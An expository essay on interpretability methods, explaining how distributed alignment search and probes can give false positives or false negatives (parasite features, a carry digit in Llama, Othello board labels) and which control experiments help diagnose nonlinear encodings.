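To add 27 and 64, we add 7 and 4, write down 1, and carry 1 into the tens column, which gives 91. The benchmark *MIB* includes a search for this carried 1 in Llama 3.1 8B. The model got 96% of such sums right with the benchmark's prompts, and over 99% in later tests by Sutter and colleagues for *Parasite Features*. But DAS with a rotation couldn't isolate the carry.

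The failure to find the carry digit looks like a false negative, since a model that adds so well might be expected to carry. In 2026, Sutter and colleagues made the alignment map slightly more flexible, and the search succeeded, but they argued that the search had found something the model doesn't use.

### The swap that should turn 91 into 81

The hypothesised algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and sets a carry variable to 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9. It then adds the carry to the tens. For 27 + 64, the ones give 11, the tens give 8 and the carry is 1, so the answer is 91.

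Suppose this sum is the base and 18 + 11 = 29 is the source. The source has no carry, because 8 + 1 = 9. Overwriting the base's carry with 0 leaves 8 in the tens place and 1 in the ones place, so the model should answer 81. This is a fairly specific prediction, because neither sum has this answer and copying the whole activation would produce 29. Swapping in the other direction should turn 29 into 39. If both sums have a carry, or neither does, the answer shouldn't change.

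Sutter and colleagues trained their maps at the last token of the prompt on 34,400 pairs that the model solves correctly, and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

Llama may not have a carry variable. It outputs "91" as a single token, so it doesn't need to finish the ones column first. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that this model represents numbers periodically, as angles on circles, and adding the angles for 27 and 64 gives the angle for 91 without a carry. But the search would also have failed if the model did have a carry variable and stored it nonlinearly.

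### Measuring along one direction and moving along another

When DAS swaps a single direction $v$ of length 1, the new activation is

$$h' = h_b + \big(v\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,v.$$

The same direction measures how the source differs from the base and determines where the base moves. Sutter and colleagues added one step. After the rotation, their map multiplies the first two coordinates by an invertible two-by-two matrix, and the intervention swaps the first of the results. This gives

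$$h' = h_b + \big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r\cdot w = 1.$$

Now $r$ measures the difference and $w$ moves the base. These vectors can point in different directions, and $w$ can be long enough to amplify a small difference. In Sutter and colleagues' version, the matrix adds only three free parameters to the millions in the rotation.

A two-dimensional example shows how much those three can matter. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for sums with a carry and −1 for sums without one, but later layers don't use it. The second coordinate is 0 for every ordinary sum. Later layers add 10 to the answer if the second coordinate rises above 3 and subtract 10 if it falls below −3.

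The base 27 + 64 is at (1, 0) and the source 18 + 11 is at (−1, 0). The rotation that moves the second coordinate furthest uses a direction at 45 degrees to both axes and takes the base to (0, −1), which is too close to zero to change the answer. With $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 2)$, the measured difference is −2, so the base moves by (−2, −4) to (−1, −4), and the answer drops from 91 to 81. The reverse swap takes (−1, 0) to (1, 4) and changes the answer from 29 to 39. If two sums have the same carry, the measured difference is zero and the swap leaves the base where it is.

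Every swap matches the hypothesis, although the network in this example never uses the coordinate that records the carry. Swapping both coordinates would expose the problem, because it would move the base to (−1, 0), where the source was, and the answer would still be 91.

In Llama, the new map worked best at layer 20 of 32, where its accuracy on new sums was at least 96.6%.

### What makes a feature a parasite

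*Parasite Features* distinguishes a feature's input side, which is its value for each input, from its output side, which is its effect on the answer. A parasite feature takes these from two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. In the example, the first coordinate separates the inputs. The alignment map joins the two directions, so a difference along the first produces a movement along the second.

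Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can do this with perfect accuracy under three conditions:

- There is a steering direction. Pushing an activation past a threshold one way gives the output for "feature present", and pushing it past a threshold the other way gives the output for "feature absent".
- There is a separating direction, along which the inputs with the feature and those without it lie on opposite sides of a clear gap.
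- The two directions aren't parallel, and each group is compact enough along the separating direction compared with its distance from the steering threshold.

The last condition ensures that a single amplification factor works for every pair. In the example, the two groups are 2 apart and the threshold is at 3, so the factor has to be more than 1.5. Suppose sums within a group also differ by up to 0.5 along the first coordinate. Swaps within a group should change nothing, so the factor has to stay below 6. The map above uses a factor of 2, which satisfies both bounds.

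These conditions don't require the model to connect the two directions. The directions can be at right angles and have unrelated meanings.

A second theorem covers rotations, which can't amplify. Its conditions are stricter, requiring the gap between the groups to be large compared with the values along the steering direction. In the example, the groups would have to lie beyond 3 and −3 instead of at 1 and −1. Parasites can therefore still occur with rotations, but less readily.

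Sutter and colleagues admit that it is hard to define when two directions are "unrelated". They count two directions as unrelated if they concern things with no causal connection in the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the other controls the output. The carry fails the first condition because carrying adds 10 in ordinary arithmetic, so whether it is a parasite depends on experiments.

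### Moving sums around the plane

The most direct check uses the two coordinates that the map mixes. Sutter and colleagues moved the activations for test sums to points all over the plane of these two coordinates, kept the rest of each activation fixed, and recorded how much the answer changed.

The sums with and without a carry formed two separate clusters, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The regions where the answer rose or fell by 10 lay further out on either side, perpendicular to the line between the clusters. If the plane held the carry, moving a sum without a carry into the other cluster should have raised its answer by 10. The plot therefore suggests that swapping both coordinates would not change the answer in Llama either.

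For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B, where the model should use the subject's number to choose the verb. The singular prompts lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and the plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. The directions that separated the inputs were no longer perpendicular to those that changed the output.

The position of the clusters seems better evidence than the right angle. The two-by-two matrix stretches the plane, so an angle in the map's coordinates may differ from the angle in the original activation. The comparison also covers only a variable that linear methods already find easily, so it doesn't show what the plot would look like for a carry that Llama used but stored on a curve.

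### Adding 7 instead of 10

Sutter and colleagues also repeated the search with a deliberately wrong hypothesis. The map still had to distinguish sums with a carry from those without, but the swap had to change the answer by some other number, such as 7, which no sensible method of addition does.

The map reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every number from 1 to 9. So the high accuracy for 10 is no evidence that Llama carries, because hypotheses that are certainly false pass the same test.

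Together with the positions of the clusters, this makes a real carry in this plane very unlikely. It doesn't prove that the result for 10 is spurious, because a real carry and nine false ones could all pass.

Adding a fixed vector can't rotate every point on a circle by the same angle, yet in Llama a single direction $w$ shifted nearly all the test answers by the required number. Sutter and colleagues show that such steering directions exist but don't explain how later layers produce the shift.

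### Removing the plane

If Llama needed the plane to compute the carry digit, removing the plane should cause errors in many sums, since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits produce a carry. But when Sutter and colleagues removed the activation's component in the plane at layer 20, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they removed random planes instead, accuracy averaged 99.12% (± 0.13 points) over ten trials.

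Deleting the learned plane hurt performance slightly more than deleting random planes, but the effect is far too small for a component that nearly half of all sums depend on. This result isn't conclusive, because Sutter and colleagues note that models sometimes compensate for a deleted component. The test also can't detect a carry stored elsewhere in the activation.

### Gender as a switch for verb number

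The search also succeeded on a task that Sutter and colleagues designed to be nonsense. As in their thought experiment, they treated a singular feminine subject as if it required "are". They trained alignment maps for this rule in Pythia-1B on 400 pairs and tested them on 50 new pairs. The more flexible map again had a strong effect, and all the prompts, masculine and feminine, lay on the singular side in the plane of its two coordinates.

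They repeated this in two other models. The scores below are natural logarithms, averaged over test pairs. For example, a score of 2.53 means the swap made the target verb form about 13 times more likely relative to the other form.

| Model | Best layer, rotation | Best layer, rotation and matrix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2.53 (13 times) | 2.46 (12 times) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 (8 times) | 2.83 (17 times) |

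For comparison, the map trained on real number agreement in Pythia-1B scored 4.3, or about 74 times.

In GPT-2 medium, the plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map. Rotations may find parasites in this model too, but Sutter and colleagues leave this open. In any case, linearly swapping a subject's gender had a sizeable effect on the verb's number, and the extra matrix did not cause this effect.

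Another example used sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", followed by a question about the sentiment, which Llama should answer from the adjectives. The map instead learned to use the subject's topic, so copying from a sentence about food pushed the answer towards "negative" and copying from one about entertainment towards "positive". On new sentences, swaps between topics made the target answer 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. The test nouns and adjectives didn't appear in training, so the map hadn't just memorised particular words.

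### Nonlinear maps on trained and random networks

The extra matrix is a small step compared with the maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, where Sutter and colleagues had tested in 2025 what happens when the maps need not be linear. They proved that for any algorithm and any network that solves the task, some invertible map aligns the two perfectly. Besides the conditions mentioned earlier, the theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can, and that the network has enough neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer.

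To test whether training can find such a map, they used reversible residual networks (RevNets), which are flexible but easy to invert. In the standard design, each layer splits the activation into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1),$$

where $F$ and $G$ can be any small neural networks. Subtracting $G(y_1)$ from $y_2$ recovers $x_2$, and subtracting $F(x_2)$ from $y_1$ then recovers $x_1$. Adding layers or making $F$ and $G$ wider makes the map more flexible.

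There were three tasks. In the equality task, which comes from the original DAS study, the model judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The distributive law task combines three yes-or-no conditions $A$, $B$ and $C$. In the name task, the model completes "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana".

| Task | Network | Largest RevNet | Accuracy, trained network | Accuracy, random weights |
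|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 3 layers of 16 neurons | 10 layers, width 16 | Near-perfect at every layer | Over 80% |
| Distributive law | 3 layers of 24 neurons | 10 layers, width 24 | Almost perfect | Often over 80% |
| Names | Pythia, 31 to 410 million parameters | 8 layers, width 64 | Near-perfect in the largest model | Near-perfect |

The random networks can't do these tasks, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But their activations still contain information about the input. A flexible map can in effect do the task itself, by using this information to compute the right answer and then moving the activation to a point that produces it.

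On the name task, a map's accuracy depended on its size. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer RevNet was almost perfectly accurate at every stage, including before training began. RevNets with one or two layers became accurate only later in training. Linear maps followed the model's own progress more closely and neared perfect accuracy only at the end.

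This makes the linear result look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize this intuition. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

### When the right algorithm is known

The distributive law task allows a more direct comparison, because two algorithms always give the same output:

$$(A \wedge B)\vee(B\wedge C) = B\wedge(A\vee C).$$

The first algorithm stores the values of $A \wedge B$ and $B \wedge C$, where $\wedge$ means "and". The second stores $B$ and $A \vee C$, where $\vee$ means "or". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first pair of values in its second layer and another to store the second pair. They then searched each network for both algorithms.

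Linear maps correctly identified the algorithm each network had learned, aligning perfectly with it and scoring only about 75% in one network and 65% in the other for the wrong algorithm. The RevNets scored close to 100% for both algorithms in both networks, so their scores didn't show which one a network had learned.

The test favoured linear maps somewhat, because the training had put each variable into its own fixed set of neurons. If a network had learned to store the variables on a curve, a test using linear maps might have rejected the right algorithm too.

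RevNets also failed on one hypothesis. In the equality task, Sutter and colleagues tested whether the network copies its first object unchanged and compares it later. All the maps scored around 50%, which is chance. A RevNet trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on them, but with 1.28 million examples it couldn't get above 55% even on the training data. The network gave each of the 1.28 million inputs they checked a different activation, so the information about the first object was probably there. The RevNet wasn't large enough to use it. A flexible map can therefore fail for reasons unrelated to whether the network uses the variable.

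### New sentences and new names

Testing on new data rules out some of these false positives, depending on what is new. In the main name experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences, and the maps for random networks passed the test. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a working map for the random 410-million-parameter network. For the trained network, the RevNet map still worked perfectly and the linear map worked fairly well.

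The earlier success on random weights therefore probably depended on the particular names. Testing on unseen words helps distinguish a random network from a trained one, but it isn't enough to rule out parasites. The map from topic to sentiment worked on unseen nouns and adjectives because Llama has general directions for topic and for sentiment, which a parasite can connect for new words as easily as for old ones.

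The carry search also passed its test on new sums. A stricter test would have left certain numbers out of training entirely, but a map that connects a general carry direction to a general steering direction would probably pass that test too.

### Why the second search doesn't explain the first failure

The original failure was a false negative only if Llama uses a carry that the rotation missed. The successful search is almost no evidence that Llama does, because it could probably have succeeded even if the model had no such variable. The same map also succeeded when a carry was supposed to change the answer by 7.

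Sutter and colleagues point out that the carry may still exist in nonlinear form. Their checks apply only to the plane that their map found. Layer 20 may also be too late to look for it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that the sum already exists at the last token after layer 18, so Llama would already have used the carry by then if it computed one. The dials make it more plausible that Llama never computes a separate carry, although they don't rule one out.

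The same doubt applies to other improvements on the benchmark. Arad and colleagues attribute large gains in locating facts about cities to nonlinear functions used during training. It would be useful to know whether the same training can make a city's country control something unrelated.

Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't remove the problem. In the small recurrent networks that repeated lists of tokens, linear searches missed tokens that the networks had certainly stored. In GPT-2 medium, a plain rotation found a link between a subject's gender and its verb's number, although English has no such link.

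## Combining decoding, behaviour and intervention to diagnose a nonlinear encoding

A failed linear search is ambiguous, and so is a successful search with a more flexible map. Both are easier to interpret if we also know whether the network solves the task, whether linear and nonlinear probes can read the variable, and what happens when a researcher swaps the whole activation instead of a small part of it. Some combinations of results point to a nonlinear encoding, but even the most suggestive one has a rival explanation, as a network with only two numbers can show.

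### A variable hidden behind a random sign

Suppose a network has to remember a variable $v$, which is either 1 or −1. It stores $v$ as the pair $(s, sv)$, where $s$ is 1 or −1 at random. There are four possible activations:

| | $s = 1$ | $s = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $v = 1$ | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| $v = -1$ | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The network answers by multiplying the two numbers. Since $s^2 = 1$, the product is always $v$, so the network always answers correctly. A nonlinear probe can learn the same multiplication and also decode $v$ perfectly.

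A linear probe can't. For either value of $v$, both coordinates average zero, so the usual training leaves the probe with zero weights and an accuracy of 50%. (A well-placed line can put three of the four points on the correct side, so 75% is possible in principle.)

Swapping one coordinate also fails. If the base is (1, 1) and the source is (−1, 1), the answer should change from 1 to −1. Swapping the first coordinate gives (−1, 1), which is right, but swapping the second leaves (1, 1), which is wrong. If the source is (1, −1) instead, only swapping the second coordinate gives the right answer. Over all pairs, each swap is right 50% of the time.

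On the pairs where the answer should change, a swap along any single line scores at most 50%. Rotating the axes first can hide this, since a swap along a line at 30 degrees to the first axis scores 75% over all pairs, because it is right whenever base and source have the same $v$. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs where the answer should change.

Swapping both coordinates scores 100%, but it replaces the whole state, so it doesn't isolate any variable. In a larger network, the same plane would be one of many subspaces, and a search with $k = 2$ would appear to succeed. But the swap would still transfer $s$ along with $v$, which would matter if the network used $s$ for anything else.

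The map $\phi(x, y) = (x, xy)$ turns each activation into $(s, v)$, and swapping the second coordinate changes $v$ alone. So the network has a clean nonlinear representation of $v$. But if we define $m = sv$, we could describe the same four points equally well by saying that the network stores $s$ and $m$ linearly, with one coordinate for each, and computes $v$ at the end.

### Othello and the wrong labels

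In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers trained probes to read from the model whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly and nonlinear ones did well, so the researchers concluded that the model did not represent the board in a simple linear form.

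A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network with different labels: "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. The table shows each probe's accuracy at its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
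| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 99.6% |

Let $v$ be the colour of a disc and $s$ the colour of the player about to move, each coded as ±1. Then $m = sv$ indicates whether the disc belongs to that player. The network stores $m$ linearly, and a nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining $m$ with $s$. A linear probe for colour can still detect empty squares, but is at chance between black and white. If about half the squares are empty, its accuracy is roughly 75%, close to what Nanda and colleagues measured.

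The first study was careful by the standards described so far. Li and colleagues also probed a network with random weights, where nonlinear probes reached only 74.6% accuracy and linear ones 73.3%, so the nonlinear probe's flexibility alone didn't explain its success on the trained network. To test whether the network used the encoded board, they changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe's prediction for one square was a different colour, then checked whether the network's predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

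Those edits worked, but so did linear ones, in which Nanda and colleagues added a vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activation at each layer. Across 1,000 test positions, the model averaged 0.10 wrong moves (illegal ones predicted plus legal ones missed) with the linear edit, 0.12 with the gradient edit and 2.72 with no edit. The intervention couldn't show that the labels were poorly chosen because, on any given turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing its owner.

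Swapping the direction's value between runs with different players to move would test whether it encodes colour or ownership. Suppose a square holds a black disc in both runs, but black moves next in the base run and white moves next in the source run. If the direction encodes colour, the swap should change nothing. If it encodes ownership, the model should now represent the disc as the opponent's, and its predicted legal moves should change accordingly.

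*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that the new labels worked, with linear accuracy rising from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5%. It gives a good reason to prefer them, namely that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Without such a reason, relabelling can rescue the linear hypothesis from any counterexample, since we can always define a new variable as whatever a direction holds. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since re-examined the broader claim about board representations in other language models.

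### What each combination suggests

In the table below, a small swap exchanges a linear subspace with far fewer dimensions than the activation, and a whole swap copies the entire activation at one position. "Yes" means that the probe decodes the variable well, or that the swap changes the output as expected from the change in the variable. For the whole swap, base and source should differ only in the variable of interest, because the swap also copies everything else the activation encodes.

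| Task solved | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Small swap | Whole swap | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The network uses the variable; it uses another one that predicts the same outputs; the swap activates an unnatural route | A task where the rival variables disagree, and a deliberately false hypothesis |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | The swap follows an unused direction; the subspace is too small; another variable shares its directions | DAS with a larger $k$, then a swap in coordinates that separate the variables |
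| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | A nonlinear code has a subspace to itself; the subspace holds a different variable; the search overfitted | Plot the activations in the subspace, then swap on new kinds of input |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | The code is nonlinear; the network stores other variables linearly and the probe combines them | Rival variables, then one specific nonlinear form |
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes | The code needs a special decoder; the probe had too little data; the activation holds a partial result or the final answer | Probes for partial results and the answer, and a decoder built for the suspected code |
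| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Later layers have already read the variable; they never use it; a backup hides the change | Swaps at earlier layers and at several positions together |
| Yes | No | No | No | No | The variable is elsewhere; the network doesn't compute it | A search over layers and positions, then a different algorithm |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | No | The activation retains information about the input that the network can't use for this task | The same probes on a random network, and a simpler task |

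The pattern in the fourth row is the usual evidence for a nonlinear encoding, and the random-sign network produces it exactly. The Othello probes also fit it when the labels are black and white. The pattern is therefore a reason to try other variables before fitting a curve.

Swapping the whole activation is a useful first step because it takes little compute, and swapping only part of the activation is unlikely to work where the full swap fails. In Liu and Chen's experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, for example, interventions at the subject's position rarely changed the choice between "he" and "she". A null result from DAS at that position would be very weak evidence about the shape of the gender representation.

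### When a probe works but its direction doesn't

The second row can arise even when the variable is linear and the network uses it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, traced one cause to how researchers fit probes. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear probe for a numerical variable, gives a lot of weight to directions along which activations hardly vary. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If we describe the activations by their principal components, the weight on each component is

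$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the variable}}{\text{variance along the component} + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary least squares.

Suppose the network uses one component, with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the probe's target, and ignores a second, with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the unused component. If the source differs from the base by (2, 0.02), a swap along the probe's direction moves the used component by 0.006 instead of 2. With a ridge penalty of $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights become 0.495 and 0.099, and a swap along the new direction moves the used component by 1.93.

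Emneby and colleagues tested this in two models. The first was a small transformer trained on symbols from a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it had to track the probability of each state, and they could calculate the correct output for any set of probabilities. In the second, Llama-2-7B, they swapped people's birth years and measured the predicted decade. The table shows average squared errors.

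| Model | Method | Error when reading the variable | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 |

In both models, the probe that decoded the variable most accurately was the least effective for changing it. In Llama, swapping along the least-squares direction worked no better than not intervening. The small transformer's data covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so neither sampling noise nor a lack of data explains the result in that model.

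The researchers chose the ridge penalty by its intervention error on the same data they used for the final scores. This favours ridge a little, although they tuned only one number. Even DAS only reduced the typical error in Llama from 3.7 decades to about 2.5. One direction carries some of the birth-year information, but these results don't show whether the rest needs more directions or a curve.

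### When an activation matters but a probe can't read it

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the opposite mismatch in a vision transformer that counts objects. The model divides an image into patches and has one activation for each patch, plus another, called CLS, that it uses to produce the answer.

One image showed a square and a rectangle, and another showed only the square. Copying the square's activation at a middle layer from the first run into the second changed the model's count from 1 to 2. Since the square is in both images, its activation must carry information about the rest of the image. Yet linear probes read the total count poorly from such middle-layer activations. In the final layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer.

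Huang and Chang trained only linear probes, so their results don't establish that the middle layers store the count nonlinearly, and their other examples suggest a simpler explanation. When they copied the rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into a run with the rectangle alone, the count rose to 2 but never to 3. The activation may therefore contain only a partial signal, such as the presence of another object. The probes also had only about 750 training images for activations with 768 entries, although this was enough for good accuracy in the final layers. A probe for the presence of another object, or one that reads several patches together, would be a better next test than a curved map.

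### Varying size, layer and position

The first control for a failed search is to repeat it with larger subspaces and elsewhere in the network. This rules out the simplest causes of a false negative, which are a $k$ that is too small, a layer where the network hasn't computed the variable yet, or a layer where the network has finished using it. In the counting model, a probe could read the answer from CLS by the middle layers, but swapping CLS changed the output only when the swap was made in the final layers.

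Probes are a poor guide to where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, a probe along one direction was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, but intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5. In another model, BAGEL, probes worked only at certain layers and a one-dimensional intervention had no effect. This doesn't rule out an effect from intervening on a larger subspace.

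Searching widely increases the risk of a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where some principal components correlated "significantly" with the sentiment of film reviews. A DAS search over 32 layers, five positions and four sizes makes 640 attempts. Choosing the best on one set of pairs and scoring it on another removes this bias, but won't detect a spurious map that generalizes.

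### Testing the search where the answer is known

Next, the researcher can run the same search on a comparable network known to store the variable linearly. If the search fails there too, the problem may be in the training or the data. Csordás and colleagues ran this check by retraining their networks without feedback. The two cases should match in dimension, amount of data and strength of signal, since otherwise the search may succeed on the linear case only because it is easier.

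Tests with known answers can also reveal false positives. Liu and Chen planted dormant pathways and showed that a search able to find a real linear variable may still select an artificial route instead.

### Trying rival variables

If the search works on known cases, the researcher should test other variables that could produce the same behaviour, to guard against the Othello mistake. The order of these tests matters. Csordás and colleagues, who tried swapping single positions before neighbouring pairs, note that if swaps of single positions succeed, swaps of pairs must succeed too. Success with pairs therefore doesn't by itself show that the network stores pairs.

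Rival explanations are most useful when they make different predictions on at least some inputs. When researchers patched Llama's month answers into ordinary sums, for example, the rival predictions were 14 and February. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists failing to rule out rivals among several common overclaims, because finding one explanation that works doesn't show that it's the only one. It also warns against giving meaning to individual directions after finding only a subspace, since the same plane has many possible axes. In the random-sign network, swapping the plane can't establish whether we should describe its contents as $s$ and $m$ or as $s$ and $v$.

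Even with this control, the researcher may have left the right variable off the list, or may have tried so many rival variables that one fits well by chance.

### Fitting one specific nonlinear form

When linear searches for plausible variables have failed, a researcher can propose an explicit formula for the code. For the random-sign network, the map $(x, xy)$ has no adjustable parameters, so if it works, it is hard to argue that the map learned the task itself. The onion intervention followed the same principle.

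A formula with few parameters reduces the risk of a false positive from overfitting, but it can produce a false negative if the real code has a slightly different shape. It can also fit a different code, as the onion formula did in large networks with linear subspaces. The parameter count has to cover the whole map, including any rotation.

There is also no universal limit on how complex the formula may be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that the right restrictions may differ between biological and artificial systems, and between tasks. A researcher can at least fix the formula before looking at the test data and compare it with alternatives of similar size.

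### Comparing with a random network

Repeating the analysis on the same architecture with random weights tests how much of the score comes from the method. If a nonlinear map succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends more specific comparisons, including partly trained networks and networks in which only one block of layers has random weights. For swaps, randomizing only the layers after the intervention seems especially useful, because it preserves the information in the activation but destroys the trained computation that was supposed to use it.

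A random network isn't a neutral baseline. Sutter and colleagues found that their nonlinear maps aligned perfectly with randomly initialized Pythia models of every size, but less well with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the name task. They suggest that the activations of these small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes information harder for a map to extract. A trained network can therefore score lower because of the geometry of its activations rather than because it lacks the variable.

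The comparison with a random network also misses false positives that depend on what the network learned in training. The map that linked a subject's gender to its verb's number relied on directions for gender and number, which a random network may not have.

### Testing on new kinds of input

A map can also succeed by fitting quirks of the training examples. For example, the map that Sutter and colleagues trained on a random network seems to have fitted particular names.

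*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives a more principled reason for this control. An algorithm should apply to an open-ended range of inputs, so a variable that exists only for the narrow set of inputs used to find it doesn't explain much. The researcher could vary sentence structure, topic or the size of the numbers, and state beforehand which changes shouldn't matter.

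If a result fails to hold on new inputs, it may have been spurious, or the network may use a different code in the new setting. Success isn't conclusive either, since parasite features can pass the same test.

### Removing what the search found

The last control tests whether the network needs the part that the search identified. If removing that part leaves ordinary behaviour intact, as with the supposed carry digit, the swap may have shown only that the researcher can use it to control the output. The test should also include removing random subspaces of the same size and, if possible, ones that contain a similar share of the activation's variance.

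*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies this test to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's answer much more often than removing the same number of random features or features that only the probe relied on. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, so this test can detect a probe that relies on information the model doesn't use.

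A small intervention effect can still be a false negative if another route compensates. Nanda and colleagues found a possible second route in OthelloGPT. Towards the end of a game, the model often computed the legal moves before the layer where their probes could read the whole board correctly. Editing the board representation in these positions still changed the predicted moves, with only 0.11 errors on average. So the network can use this representation without necessarily depending on it for every prediction.

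A large intervention effect doesn't identify the variable either. In the random-sign network, setting either coordinate to zero makes their product zero and reduces accuracy to chance, even though neither coordinate alone holds $v$.
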